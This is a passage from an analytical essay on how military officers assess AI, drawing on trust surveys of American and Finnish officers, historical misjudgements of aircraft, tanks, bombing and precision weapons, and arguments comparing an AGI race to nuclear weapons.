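In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used an experiment to study which AI systems senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges would be willing to use. This information is useful to procurement offices, and they can't get it from general forecasts about AI. The experiment took place in October 2023, and the paper appeared in January 2026.

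Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate a series of imaginary products. The products share the same attributes, such as precision, but a computer randomly picks each attribute's level from a few options. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equal opponent. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology, from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

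Because the computer picks every level at random, the versions with high precision and those with low precision are on average alike in other respects. Apart from chance, any difference in their ratings must therefore come from precision. Technologies with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, an effect of 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. Changing nine things at once also makes it harder for respondents to give the answer that looks best.

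| Attribute | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level against 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum against moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International against none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full against shared control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence against strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High against medium | +0.05 |
| Soldiers saved | About 200 against 0–2 | Higher |
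| Platform | Ground or space against air | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia and others against Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers by a wide margin. They also distrusted full autonomy more when the system carried out strikes. Systems under international rules received an average rating of 0.67 and those under American rules 0.66, so the officers seem to have wanted some oversight without minding much who provided it. These ratings hardly support Lushenko's emphasis on the value of international oversight.

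Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference. This is surprising because American leaders often justify AI by pointing to rivals. But the sample was small, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko said that there were nearly one hundred usable responses and that they did not represent the US military as a whole, or its army and navy.

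More importantly, the two accounts differ on what kind of decision the results apply to. The 2026 paper presents them as evidence about AI in strategic-level decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. The earlier article presents the same experiment as a study of trust in machines "on the battlefield", which fits the scenario better. The officers rated armed or unarmed systems by their precision and the deaths they caused, and nobody asked them whether they would take a machine's advice about going to war. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until somebody does, the results are best read as evidence about trust in AI at the tactical level.

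They also predate today's models. In October 2023 ChatGPT was less than a year old, and there was nothing like the systems that Lyons called revolutionary in 2026. The general level of trust may well have changed since then. The preferences for precision and few civilian deaths have probably changed less, because officers were reacting to described features and not to any product they had used.

### Cadets

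*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that research often assumes junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 American officer cadets at universities across the country. The cadets did trust the technologies more than the senior officers had. According to the Modern War Institute article, they were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission.

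People's stated trust in machines may not match how they respond to a machine's advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested behaviour directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, 236 of 529 invited West Point cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They then received advice they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

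In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets changed their answers to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time.

One weakness of the comparison is that the cadets did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right against the public's 52 per cent. The public's score is about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores in a statistical model. They couldn't adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI tools became familiar to many students. They think West Point's training may explain the gap but say they can't prove it.

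The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. Despite their excitement, they were also more doubtful about its accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, whereas among the public those who agreed were ahead by 27 points.

### Finland and other countries

The most useful evidence from outside the United States comes from Finland. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents were 69 per cent of those invited, and most had served for ten to fifteen years. This sample is much better than the American convenience samples because the researchers invited whole classes and most people answered, presumably including officers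 with no special interest in AI.

The officers rated six statements on a five-point scale and could add comments. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human supervises and can step in. Many said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield only if the system had been thoroughly tested and they understood how it worked. Others thought such a picture would often be better than one made by people.

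One answer changed between the surveys. By the autumn of 2025, opposition to limiting forces' use of AI to routine data collection and monitoring had grown markedly. Most of the comments said that Finland should use AI as widely as possible, since restraint would only give the adversary the advantage. The two surveys reached different classes, so individual respondents may not have changed their minds. The war in Ukraine and better AI tools could both explain the shift, and the survey can't separate their effects.

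The wording probably raised support somewhat. Turunen and Keinonen told the officers to assume there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar solution. These assumptions removed two of the first objections a cautious officer would normally raise.

There is less evidence from other countries. Turunen and Keinonen cite a 2019 survey of Australian cadets who, like the Finnish respondents, wanted people to stay involved in decisions and trusted autonomous systems more when they understood them. Lushenko cites 2025 research on senior British officers at Britain's joint staff college, who weighed similar factors to the Americans. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading AI adoption. It predicts that AI will change how command posts work and even how soldiers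 see themselves, but that the change won't be linear. Such interviews can uncover reasons that a five-point scale misses, though they can't show how common a view is.

None of these studies covers serving Chinese or Russian officers. The nearest substitute is the articles in Chinese military journals that Bresnick reviewed, but their writers chose what to publish and worked under censorship. Claims about what "the military" thinks of AI therefore apply mostly to Americans and a few of their allies.

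### Trust is not strategic significance

Studies of attitudes to AI have measured several different things. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Support means wanting the forces to adopt it, and an officer can have one without the other. The Finnish officers supported AI partly because Russia uses it, while in Lushenko's experiment a rival's use of a technology had no clear effect on trust. Both reactions make sense because a Russian targeting system gives Finland a reason to want one but doesn't make the Finnish one more accurate. One of Lushenko's officers wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but then accepted that it was a big part of the future.

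A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2032 and a high estimate of the risk of losing control are also separate from a view about the balance between states. An official could hold both and still expect that balance to stay the same, if they think every major power will get the technology at about the same time and run the same risks.

Few researchers have asked directly about strategic significance. The American survey came closest, in an optional section on nuclear weapons. Of the 42 people who answered that section, 76 per cent expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and 12 per cent expected no significant change. In their comments, these respondents disagreed about whether AI would strengthen deterrence.

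Lushenko concludes that AI may be changing the character of war but not its nature, and that leaders should lower their expectations. Many officers would agree, but the experiment didn't test either claim. AI can still alter the balance of power when one side's officers distrust it, if the enemy's officers trust their own AI and that AI works.

The Finnish officers did reason about strategic significance when they considered whether a war fought only in cyberspace was possible in the near future. They were sharply divided. Many of those who thought it unlikely argued that cyber operations alone can't take territory or force an opponent to comply. Others believed that cyber operations could settle some disputes between states but couldn't subjugate a country. Both views concern what one state can make another do, but they are about cyber operations in general, with or without AI. A comparable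 question about AI might be whether Russia, with systems three years ahead of NATO's, could extract a concession from Finland that it can't extract now. None of the published results answers a question of that kind.

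## How well have armed forces judged new technologies before?

No two states with advanced AI have yet fought a war against each other, so people assessing it have to reason from wars and weapons they know. Admiral Bradley compared AI to the bow, the machine gun and the Tomahawk missile, while Horowitz preferred to compare it to electricity. Both were using historical analogy: they inferred that because AI resembles a past case in some respects, AI will resemble that case in others.

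The value of such an inference depends partly on how well armed forces have judged new technologies before. They have dismissed some weapons that later sank their ships and wrongly expected others to win wars.

### How officials use the past

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) studied how American leaders decided to escalate in Vietnam. He found that they used analogies to define the situation, judge what was at stake and find an option, and then to assess that option's chances of success, its morality and its dangers.

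In 1965 many of the president's advisers compared Vietnam to the Korean War. They saw another communist north attacking its southern neighbour, with much more than one small country at stake. The comparison was an argument for sending American troops and gave reason to expect success, since intervention had saved South Korea. Defending the victim of an attack also seemed right. The danger was that China would join in, as it had in 1950, and Khong argues that this explains why the United States escalated gradually. Another comparison, with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, suggested that the United States would fail, but it had little influence.

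Some scholars doubt that analogies guide decisions. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* notes that political actors also invoke historical lessons to sell policies they already want. Khong replies that the advisers used the same analogies in private, where they had no public to persuade. Comparing private and public statements would also be a useful test for officials who talk about AI, but outsiders can rarely do this until the archives open.

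The 2026 survey of American practitioners drew on Robert Jervis's work on misperception. Jervis concluded that an event shapes people's later judgments most if they lived through it, if it came early in their careers, if it had large consequences for them or their country, and if they know few other cases. People also notice what happened more than why. According to Defense One (2018), people give too much weight to vivid or recent events because these come to mind easily. It gives the example of Washington in 1950, when the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China were both less than a year old.

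American officers who had served in Vietnam fit Jervis's description. According to American Heritage's *War Against History*, Colin Powell and many others of that generation came to accept only overwhelming force, applied as close to all at once as possible. But Jervis also wrote that "different people use the same event to support different policies." Levy's *Learning and foreign policy* lists Harry Truman in Korea, Anthony Eden at Suez and John Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis as leaders who invoked the lessons of Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Eden went to war, while Kennedy imposed a blockade.

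In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a precaution for officials who compare a present situation with a past one. Officials should first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming, then list the likenesses and differences between the two cases. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the book as an attempt to improve the haphazard uses of history that had contributed to policy failures. The method takes minutes and catches crude mistakes, but it doesn't show which differences matter, which was the hard part for the officers who argued about a sunken battleship in 1921.

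### The sinking of the *Ostfriesland*

In late 1920 the US Navy tested bombs on an old battleship, the *Indiana*. Captain William Leahy, who directed naval gunnery for the tests, reported that aerial bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. His evidence was poor. According to Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), aircraft had dropped only dummy bombs filled with sand, and the navy then set off explosives where they had landed. It credited the bombs with 11 per cent accuracy, when other evidence suggested about 40 per cent, and so set off fewer charges.

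Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the deputy head of the army's air service, told Congress the following January that his airmen could sink any ship in existence. He had a stake in the claim because he wanted an air force independent of the army and navy. He also wanted it to take over coastal defence, which brought in a large share of a shrinking budget. With two resolutions pending in Congress, the navy agreed to joint tests off Virginia, mostly on captured German ships.

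Captain Alfred Johnson, who directed the air operations, later distinguished three purposes for the bombing tests in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* (1959). The public wanted to know whether aircraft could sink battleships and make navies obsolete. The navy wanted to measure what each type of bomb did to each type of ship, and the airmen saw a sporting contest. A single test could hardly satisfy all three groups, because the navy needed pauses to inspect the damage and the airmen needed to keep bombing.

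The main target was the *Ostfriesland*, a battleship that had survived 18 shell hits and a mine in 1916. According to *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), aircraft dropped 57 bombs of up to 1,000 pounds on 20 and 21 July 1921, and 16 hit. The hits did less damage than the near misses, which burst under water and opened leaks. By noon on the second day the stern had sunk by five feet. Then seven aircraft arrived with 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell had told his pilots to aim for the water beside the hull, and none of the bombs hit the ship. The *Ostfriesland* sank 22 minutes after the first of them fell.

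Mitchell told Congress that the test had shown "beyond a doubt" that enough bombers could defend the country against invasion (Orr, 2021, *100 Years Later*). The Joint Army and Navy Board, in a report signed by General John Pershing, concluded that aircraft, like submarines and mines, had added to the dangers facing battleships but had not made battleships obsolete. Both sides made justified complaints about the test's rules.

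| Condition of the test | Whom it helped | What happened in the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| The ship lay at anchor | Airmen | High-level bombers rarely hit moving warships, but dive bombers and torpedo aircraft did |
| No crew fought the flooding | Airmen | Crews saved many damaged ships |
| No guns or fighters defended the ship | Airmen | Defences made attacks costly, but aircraft still sank battleships |
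| Destroyers marked the route to the target | Airmen | Aircraft found fleets far out at sea |
| Airmen could not use torpedoes | The ship | Torpedoes did much of the damage at Pearl Harbor |
| The ship carried no ammunition | The ship | The *Arizona*'s ammunition exploded at Pearl Harbor |
| Inspectors interrupted the attack | The ship | Attackers did not stop for inspections |

An earlier test that summer was more realistic in that the planes had to find their target, but the public found it dull. Thirteen seaplanes searched the ocean for the *Iowa*, an old American battleship that the navy steered by radio, and dropped dummy bombs on it from 4,000 feet. Two of the 80 bombs hit. Time's *Direct Hits* describes a British test in which all 114 bombs dropped on the *Agamemnon* missed. The US Navy's senior advisory board used these figures to defend the battleship, although the *Ostfriesland*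 test had shown that a near miss could do more damage than a hit.

The officers who defended the battleship were good at identifying differences between the test and a war, but much worse at judging which would last. Johnson wrote in 1921 that aircraft would not seriously threaten ships more than 200 miles from shore until heavy bombers could fly from aircraft carriers. This was correct, but the United States, which then had no carriers, commissioned its first the next year.

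On 29 November 1941, the programme for the Army–Navy football game carried a picture of the *Arizona* and a caption saying that no battleship had yet been sunk by bombs. Japanese carrier aircraft sank the *Arizona* eight days later. Three days after that, land-based Japanese aircraft, using mainly torpedoes, sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* while it was moving at sea and firing back.

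Mitchell was right about the battleship, then, but he claimed a good deal more. He declared that aviation would make armies and surface navies obsolete, and it did neither. His airmen had also bombed a ship at anchor from a low height, about 2,000 feet. Bombing from high altitude, where guns were less of a danger, worked badly against moving ships. Johnson had heard that Japanese high-flying bombers never hit an American warship under way. The aircraft that ended the battleship's dominance in the Pacific flew mostly from carriers, which belonged to navies that had kept their own air arms. Mitchell's plan would have taken the US Navy's away. (Johnson, as a retired admiral, enjoyed pointing this out, but the carrier battles bear him out.)

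The effect of the test itself is harder to judge. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* credits it with forcing admirals and generals to reconsider the aeroplane, although the conditions were highly unrealistic. The navy opened a Bureau of Aeronautics within weeks. But an arms control treaty soon stopped battleship construction for other reasons and left the navy with two unfinished battlecruisers to turn into carriers.

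### Similar tanks, different armies

The argument in 1921 was about what a machine could do, but the major armies broadly knew what tanks could do. Britain and France had both used them in the First World War. In May 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and several French types had better guns and thicker armour.

The French spread many of their tanks among the infantry and kept them to a timetable set from above. The Germans grouped theirs into armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, linked by radio, and expected commanders to push through a gap without waiting for orders. Germany defeated France in six weeks. Britain had tested a mechanised force in 1927 and then disbanded it. The Soviet Union had perhaps the most advanced theory of tank warfare, but Stalin had many of the people who developed it shot, and the army broke up its large tank formations.

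In *The Military-Technical Revolution*, an assessment he wrote for the Pentagon ten years before its publication, Krepinevich (2002) contrasts Germany's advantage on land with the war at sea. Japan and the United States had both seen what carriers could do, so neither dominated the other as Germany dominated Europe. On this account, the size of an advantage depends on what rivals fail to do, which no study of the technology alone can reveal. A French officer who inspected a German tank in 1938 would therefore have learned little about the danger.

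The contrast between German innovation and French backwardness can be exaggerated. Germany had only ten armoured divisions in the campaign, and most of its army travelled on foot and used horses to pull its guns. The attack through the Ardennes was a gamble that succeeded partly because the French command had sent its best reserves north. Had it been deployed better, the same French army with the same doctrine might have held out, and historians would now praise German organisation less. Germany also lost the war despite the campaigns its methods won, and Krepinevich himself dates its dominance in land warfare only from 1939 to 1942.

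### Admiral Leahy and the atomic bomb

By 1945 William Leahy, who had written the report on the *Indiana*, was the most senior officer in the American armed forces and President Truman's chief of staff. After the engineer Vannevar Bush explained to Truman how an atomic bomb worked, Leahy told the president, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The remark appears in an official U.S. Army history (1957) of the decision to use the bomb.

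Doubt was reasonable at the time, because nobody knew whether an atomic bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode. The secretary of war gave the real possibility of a dud as one reason against staging a demonstration for the Japanese. But Leahy was wrong to be certain it would fail. In his memoirs, *I Was There* (1950), he attributed the error to his long experience with explosives in the navy, where he had specialised in gunnery and run the Bureau of Ordnance. He knew a great deal about chemical explosives, but the new weapon got its energy from splitting atomic nuclei, so the relevant experts were physicists. The word "bomb" probably made the mistake easier, and Leahy later decided that it was the wrong word.

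Leahy wrongly predicted that the atomic bomb would not work, and people who quote him against sceptical officers usually leave out his other judgment, that the bomb was of no material help in the war against Japan because the blockade and conventional bombing had already defeated the country. Historians still argue about this. An officer can be badly wrong about whether a weapon will work and still be right about whether it will change the outcome of a war.

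### The claim that bombing alone would win

Others had long shared Leahy's confidence in conventional bombing and blockade. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that bombers would break a nation's will so fast that its army and navy would hardly matter. Stanley Baldwin, who had twice been Britain's prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected an air attack lasting 60 days to kill about 600,000 people.

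German bombing killed roughly a tenth of that number of British civilians during the whole war. The planners had extrapolated from a few raids in the First World War, and they underestimated how much shelters, evacuation and repairs would help people cope. The much heavier bombing of Germany also failed to produce the collapse its advocates had hoped for. German arms production kept rising until mid-1944. The bombing did real harm to fuel supplies and railways and drew fighters and guns away from the front, but Allied armies still had to occupy the country.

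In April 1945 General Douglas MacArthur cited the German case when he argued for invading Japan, calling reliance on bombing alone an unproved formula. Admiral Ernest King and other senior naval officers believed that air and sea power could defeat Japan without an invasion. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air force's official history, records the same split among American leaders and their eventual decision to invade that November.

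Japan surrendered in August, before any invasion. By then it had suffered the blockade, the burning of its cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, so advocates of almost any theory can cite the surrender as evidence. At most, the surrender shows that air and sea power may be enough to defeat an island that has already lost its fleet and its imports, which is much less than Douhet had promised.

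In all these forecasts, physical damage led to political surrender, with little explanation of how. Aircraft did become very destructive, and they changed every campaign of the war. But their advocates misjudged the strategic significance of that destruction because they overestimated what it would make a government do.

### A revolution in military affairs

From the mid-1970s, Soviet military writers argued that precision munitions, wide-area sensors and computerised command would together bring another major change in warfare, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank. The Soviets called a network that finds targets and quickly strikes them a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, with coining "revolution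 in military affairs" in 1982, though the discussion had begun earlier.

The weapons that worried the Soviet writers were largely American. The people in Washington who took the theory most seriously worked in the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that Andrew Marshall had run since 1973. It compared the long-term strengths of the United States and its rivals. In his foreword to Krepinevich's assessment, Marshall recalls that American forces were laying the groundwork while the Soviets did the thinking. His office concluded that further investment in these weapons would be useful because it would make the Soviets more anxious.

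The evidence for a military revolution was partly circular, because Soviet theorists inferred one from American programmes and Marshall's office then took them seriously enough to test their claim. Something similar can happen with AI when American and Chinese officials each cite the other country's interest as proof that AI is important.

Marshall asked Krepinevich, then an army officer on his staff, to lead the test, and Krepinevich circulated the result in July 1992. He defined a military-technical revolution as new technology combined with new organisation and ways of operating, which together fundamentally change the character and conduct of operations. Analysts still look for this combination. Readers kept reducing the idea to technology, so Marshall's office replaced the term "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs".

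Krepinevich expected military capabilities to grow at least tenfold compared with similar forces of the previous 10 to 20 years, and thought the transition might take several decades. He defines a revolution by the size of the change, so it can be slow. He notes that the shift to mobile, mechanised warfare between the two world wars took a generation.

Krepinevich and Marshall relied heavily on analogy with the 1920s and 1930s, both to specify the scale of change they expected and because American military institutions still resembled those of that period. Krepinevich found about two earlier military revolutions in the 20th century and probably two in the 19th. These cases show that revolutions happen, but not how often well-informed groups have expected one that never came. Marshall's office convened many expert panels and reached an apparent consensus, but people invited to discuss a revolution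 may be less likely than others to doubt it.

### What the Gulf War seemed to prove

The war over Kuwait broke out while Marshall was planning the study. On 24 January 1991, a week into the bombing of Iraq, he and Krepinevich discussed how they would recognise a new form of blitzkrieg. A month later the American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. According to American Heritage's *Saigon Desert Storm*, 147 Americans were killed in action. The American commanders were all Vietnam veterans.

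Jervis would expect people to overlearn from the 1991 Gulf War because it was vivid, recent, successful and witnessed at first hand. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, predicted that it would rank with 1914, Munich and Vietnam as a source of lessons. Many commentators credited stealth aircraft, guided weapons and electronics for the victory, and concluded that even smarter weapons were the best investment. Rochlin and Demchak report that critics urged caution, because after the first few days both the air and the ground war looked more like a structured training exercise than a contest. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past battles, describes a standoff between those who believed in technology and those who believed in training, with both sides taking the war as proof.

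In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that the two main explanations for the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War were both wrong. The usual explanation, as he describes it, was that advanced technology destroyed the Iraqis' equipment or broke their will before much close combat took place. Yet many Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and some Republican Guard units stood and fought. The main rival explanation was that Iraq's forces had poor morale, training and leadership. But armies had beaten much less skilled opponents before and still suffered heavier losses.

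Biddle's own explanation is that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles showed American gunners where the tanks were and barely slowed a modern shell. Iraqi commanders often failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn of an attack. An attacker with older weapons might have exploited only some of these mistakes. American crews exploited nearly all of them because they could see through dust and darkness with thermal sights and hit targets at long range. Against an enemy who made few mistakes, the same sights and guns would have achieved much less.

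Two further pieces of evidence supported Biddle's argument. US Marines attacked with older tanks that lacked thermal sights, yet they too suffered few losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone. Biddle also ran a computer simulation of a tank battle known as 73 Easting, varying the Americans' equipment and the Iraqis' competence. The result was much less lopsided when either the Americans had worse equipment or the Iraqis were more competent. The simulation is weaker evidence than the Marines' low losses because its results depend on its assumptions.

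His view implies that better weapons make training more valuable, so a ministry that cuts training to pay for new equipment may end up with less of an advantage. He restated the argument in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre. His book *Military Power* (2004) widened it by comparing battles from 1918, 1944 and 1991. He finds that what he calls force employment, meaning how an army uses what it has, explains success better than technology or numbers do. Force employment includes the use of cover, dispersion and cooperation between different arms.

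Evidence that skill matters doesn't count against Krepinevich, because he had said from the start that new weapons needed new methods and organisation. But he thought armies would need profoundly new ways of fighting, whereas Biddle thinks the methods that let soldiers survive firepower in 1918 still work and that new weapons mostly make it more dangerous to neglect them. A single war against a badly trained opponent couldn't show which of them was right.

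Chinese military writers concluded from the Gulf War that their forces had to learn joint operations, in which the services fight together, and accepted the American idea of a revolution in military affairs. They neglected the role of superior training, according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018). China's present theory of "informatised" and then "intelligentised" warfare follows the same line of thought. Its officers' complaints that commanders cannot judge a situation or make decisions may do so too.

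### From Kosovo to Kabul

Through the 1990s American strategists interpreted new wars in line with the lesson they had drawn from the Gulf War. Malkasian points out in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that local ground forces fought in both Bosnia and Kosovo, but this didn't change the conclusion that the United States could reach its goals largely through air power. Few people saw the failure in Somalia in 1993 as a sign of the limits of technology.

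The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq at first looked like further confirmation. Afghan militias, backed by a few special forces teams and heavy precision bombing, took Kabul in November 2001, about five weeks after the first American strikes. Baghdad fell in April 2003, three weeks after the invasion began. Biddle also studied the Afghan campaign and noticed that al-Qaeda's fighters soon learned to disperse and hide. In March 2002, American infantry in the mountains ran into many positions that days of surveillance had missed.

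The insurgencies that followed were much stronger evidence against the theory. Iraqi and Afghan insurgents lived among civilians and planted roadside bombs instead of massing tanks that American forces could hit. To find them, those forces needed informants and local allies more than long-range weapons. The United States left Afghanistan after 20 years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 with little more than rifles and trucks.

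A state's enemies choose how to fight. If its superiority in one kind of war leads them to choose another, that superiority can be real and still have less strategic significance than its admirals and generals expect. Defenders of the revolution can say that it was always about wars between regular armies, although Krepinevich's assessment did include unconventional warfare, as the last of ten headings. They can also say that American superiority may have deterred wars, which is plausible but almost impossible to test.

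### Errors in both directions

The officers who underestimated aircraft mostly described the machines of their day accurately. Their mistake was to treat short range or weak engines as permanent limits of aviation. An official who dismisses AI agents because this year's versions lose track of long tasks may be making the same mistake. Such limits often disappear, but officials can't be sure when they will, and Johnson's 20-year wait for the carrier to prove itself would be a long time for a defence budget to cover.

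People who overestimated bombers and precision weapons tended to calculate their effects as if the enemy would not adapt. Enemies then built shelters, moved factories or stopped gathering in the open. Observers also tend to credit a machine with what its users achieved, as they did with German tanks in 1940 and American tanks in 1991.

Self-interest affected both kinds of judgment. In 1921 one could have guessed most officers' opinion of the battleship from which service they belonged to. Agreement within a service is weak evidence, because its members share the interest as well as the information. Self-interested opinions can still be right, as Mitchell's was about the *Ostfriesland* despite his ambition.

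The famous cases cannot show which error is more common, because writers choose them for their drama, and a sceptic who turned out to be right seldom makes a dramatic story. When Johnson wrote about the bombing tests, he also warned that poison gas might spread through a warship's ventilation and disable the whole crew, a "new menace" that navies would have to guard against. The threat never materialised, and nobody cites his warning. John Fisher, the British admiral behind the *Dreadnought*, said that submersible battleships would replace surface ones. The US Navy had great hopes for giant airships, but one of these, the *Akron*, crashed in 1933, and the officer who had led Johnson's flying boats in 1921 died in the crash.

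A handful of stories about battleships and bombs can't show how often officials misjudge new technology. To estimate that rate, a researcher would need a complete set of cases, such as every weapon that one navy was studying in 1921. They could then record what officers had expected of each weapon before anyone knew the result, and count the overestimates and underestimates. Few officers learn to look for such a base rate. Stigler (2025), in *Reason for Victory*, observes that officers theorise constantly in their work, often from limited evidence, but that military education doesn't guarantee them any grounding in how to assess a theory.

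## Is AI comparable to nuclear weapons?

Officials who think AI could determine which state dominates the rest tend to compare it to the atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb first, and Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima. If AI gives the first country to develop it a similar advantage, coming second could be disastrous, and a ministry that treated AI as just another piece of equipment would be making a historic mistake.

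### Admiral Radakin's argument

Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, Knighton's predecessor as head of the British armed forces, made the comparison in Washington on 14 August 2025, in what was probably his last public speech in the job. CSIS, the think tank that hosted him, published the transcript as *Reflections from the UK's Chief of the Defence Staff* (2025). Radakin said that whoever reaches AGI, and then superintelligence, will have "an enormous military advantage". He said he might currently be ten minutes faster than an opponent at targeting a data centre, but that this margin was shrinking. If superintelligence put him one second behind, he said, "I may never catch up."

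He called this a race "we must win", but conceded that only a few countries could compete. He therefore argued that allies should think about superintelligence as they once thought about nuclear weapons. He endorsed a suggestion from Gundbert Scherf of Helsing, a German defence company, that they consider pooling their efforts in "a Manhattan-type endeavor", a reference to the American project that built the atomic bomb. In his view, allies could then share the result, and superintelligence might become a foundation of a nation's safety alongside nuclear collective security and the American alliance.

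Radakin was more sceptical about some other technologies. In the same discussion, he worried that people were becoming "drone-tastic" (Breaking Defense, *Beware ‘drone-tastic’ thinking*). He expected submarines to remain dominant under water and thought autonomy still had "a long way to go". These views are consistent if drones matter mostly at the tactical level and superintelligence at the strategic level. But he was also less sure about AI when answering questions than in his prepared text. He said AI would first speed up fighting, and that it was still an open question whether it would later lift a few nations far above the others, as nuclear weapons had. He thought small powers might even use it to undermine large ones.

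His targeting example is weaker than it seems. If one side's lead shrinks from ten minutes to one second, the two sides are becoming more equal, unless that second decides the outcome. It might in a duel between two missile batteries. But in a war with thousands of targets, including submarines that neither side can find, a force that is always a second late keeps most of its weapons, even though it loses some data centres.

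Spelled out, the argument that AI could give one state a decisive advantage has four premises:

- there is a threshold of AI capability that matters far more than ordinary progress
- the state that crosses it first gains a large lead
- that state can turn its lead into military power
- rivals cannot catch up or interfere in time

All four premises must be true for the argument to hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should put the chance of a decisive advantage at about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent. Officials who differ moderately on each premise can therefore reach very different estimates, although even a 6 per cent chance of domination by a rival would justify some precautions.

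### Would there be a threshold and a lasting lead?

Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded once the first test bomb exploded in New Mexico. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, a 2019 essay by Martin and Halina, contrasts this with AGI, where researchers don't agree on what would count as success. AI abilities also improve unevenly. Anthropic's Mythos model was much better at hacking than earlier models, but that didn't show how good it would be at planning a campaign.

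The best reply is to define the threshold by AI's effect on progress rather than by human ability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry about the point at which AI systems can do AI research largely by themselves, with each generation helping to build the next.

Suppose country A is six months ahead of country B, and that AI research becomes ten times faster once a country crosses a certain threshold. In the six months before B crosses it, A makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. B then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but the gap in research progress is now ten times larger, even though B made no mistakes.

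This is a good argument for taking the threshold seriously, though it depends heavily on the speed-up. New ideas in AI have to be tested in experiments, which take computing time, so if chips are scarce, a tenfold increase in ideas could produce a much smaller increase in results. If progress slows down again at some higher level, B will also catch up there.

The record so far suggests that leads in AI are short. The United States had the only atomic bombs for about four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan 2026), written nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos, reports the company's estimate that others would match the model within six to 18 months. Krishnan, a US naval reserve intelligence officer, thinks even 18 months is optimistic.

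Krishnan also calls Mythos a "nuclear moment", but means nearly the opposite of what Radakin meant. Nuclear weapons let one state coerce another without first defeating it in battle, and Krishnan expects AI models that can hack to give a similar power to almost anyone, including criminals. Officials who compare AI to nuclear weapons may therefore be predicting either that AI will concentrate power or that it will spread power more widely.

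### Could a lead in AI overcome nuclear weapons?

Radakin took nuclear weapons as the model for superintelligence, but James Fearon, an American political scientist, argues that other countries' nuclear weapons are also the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into dominance. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

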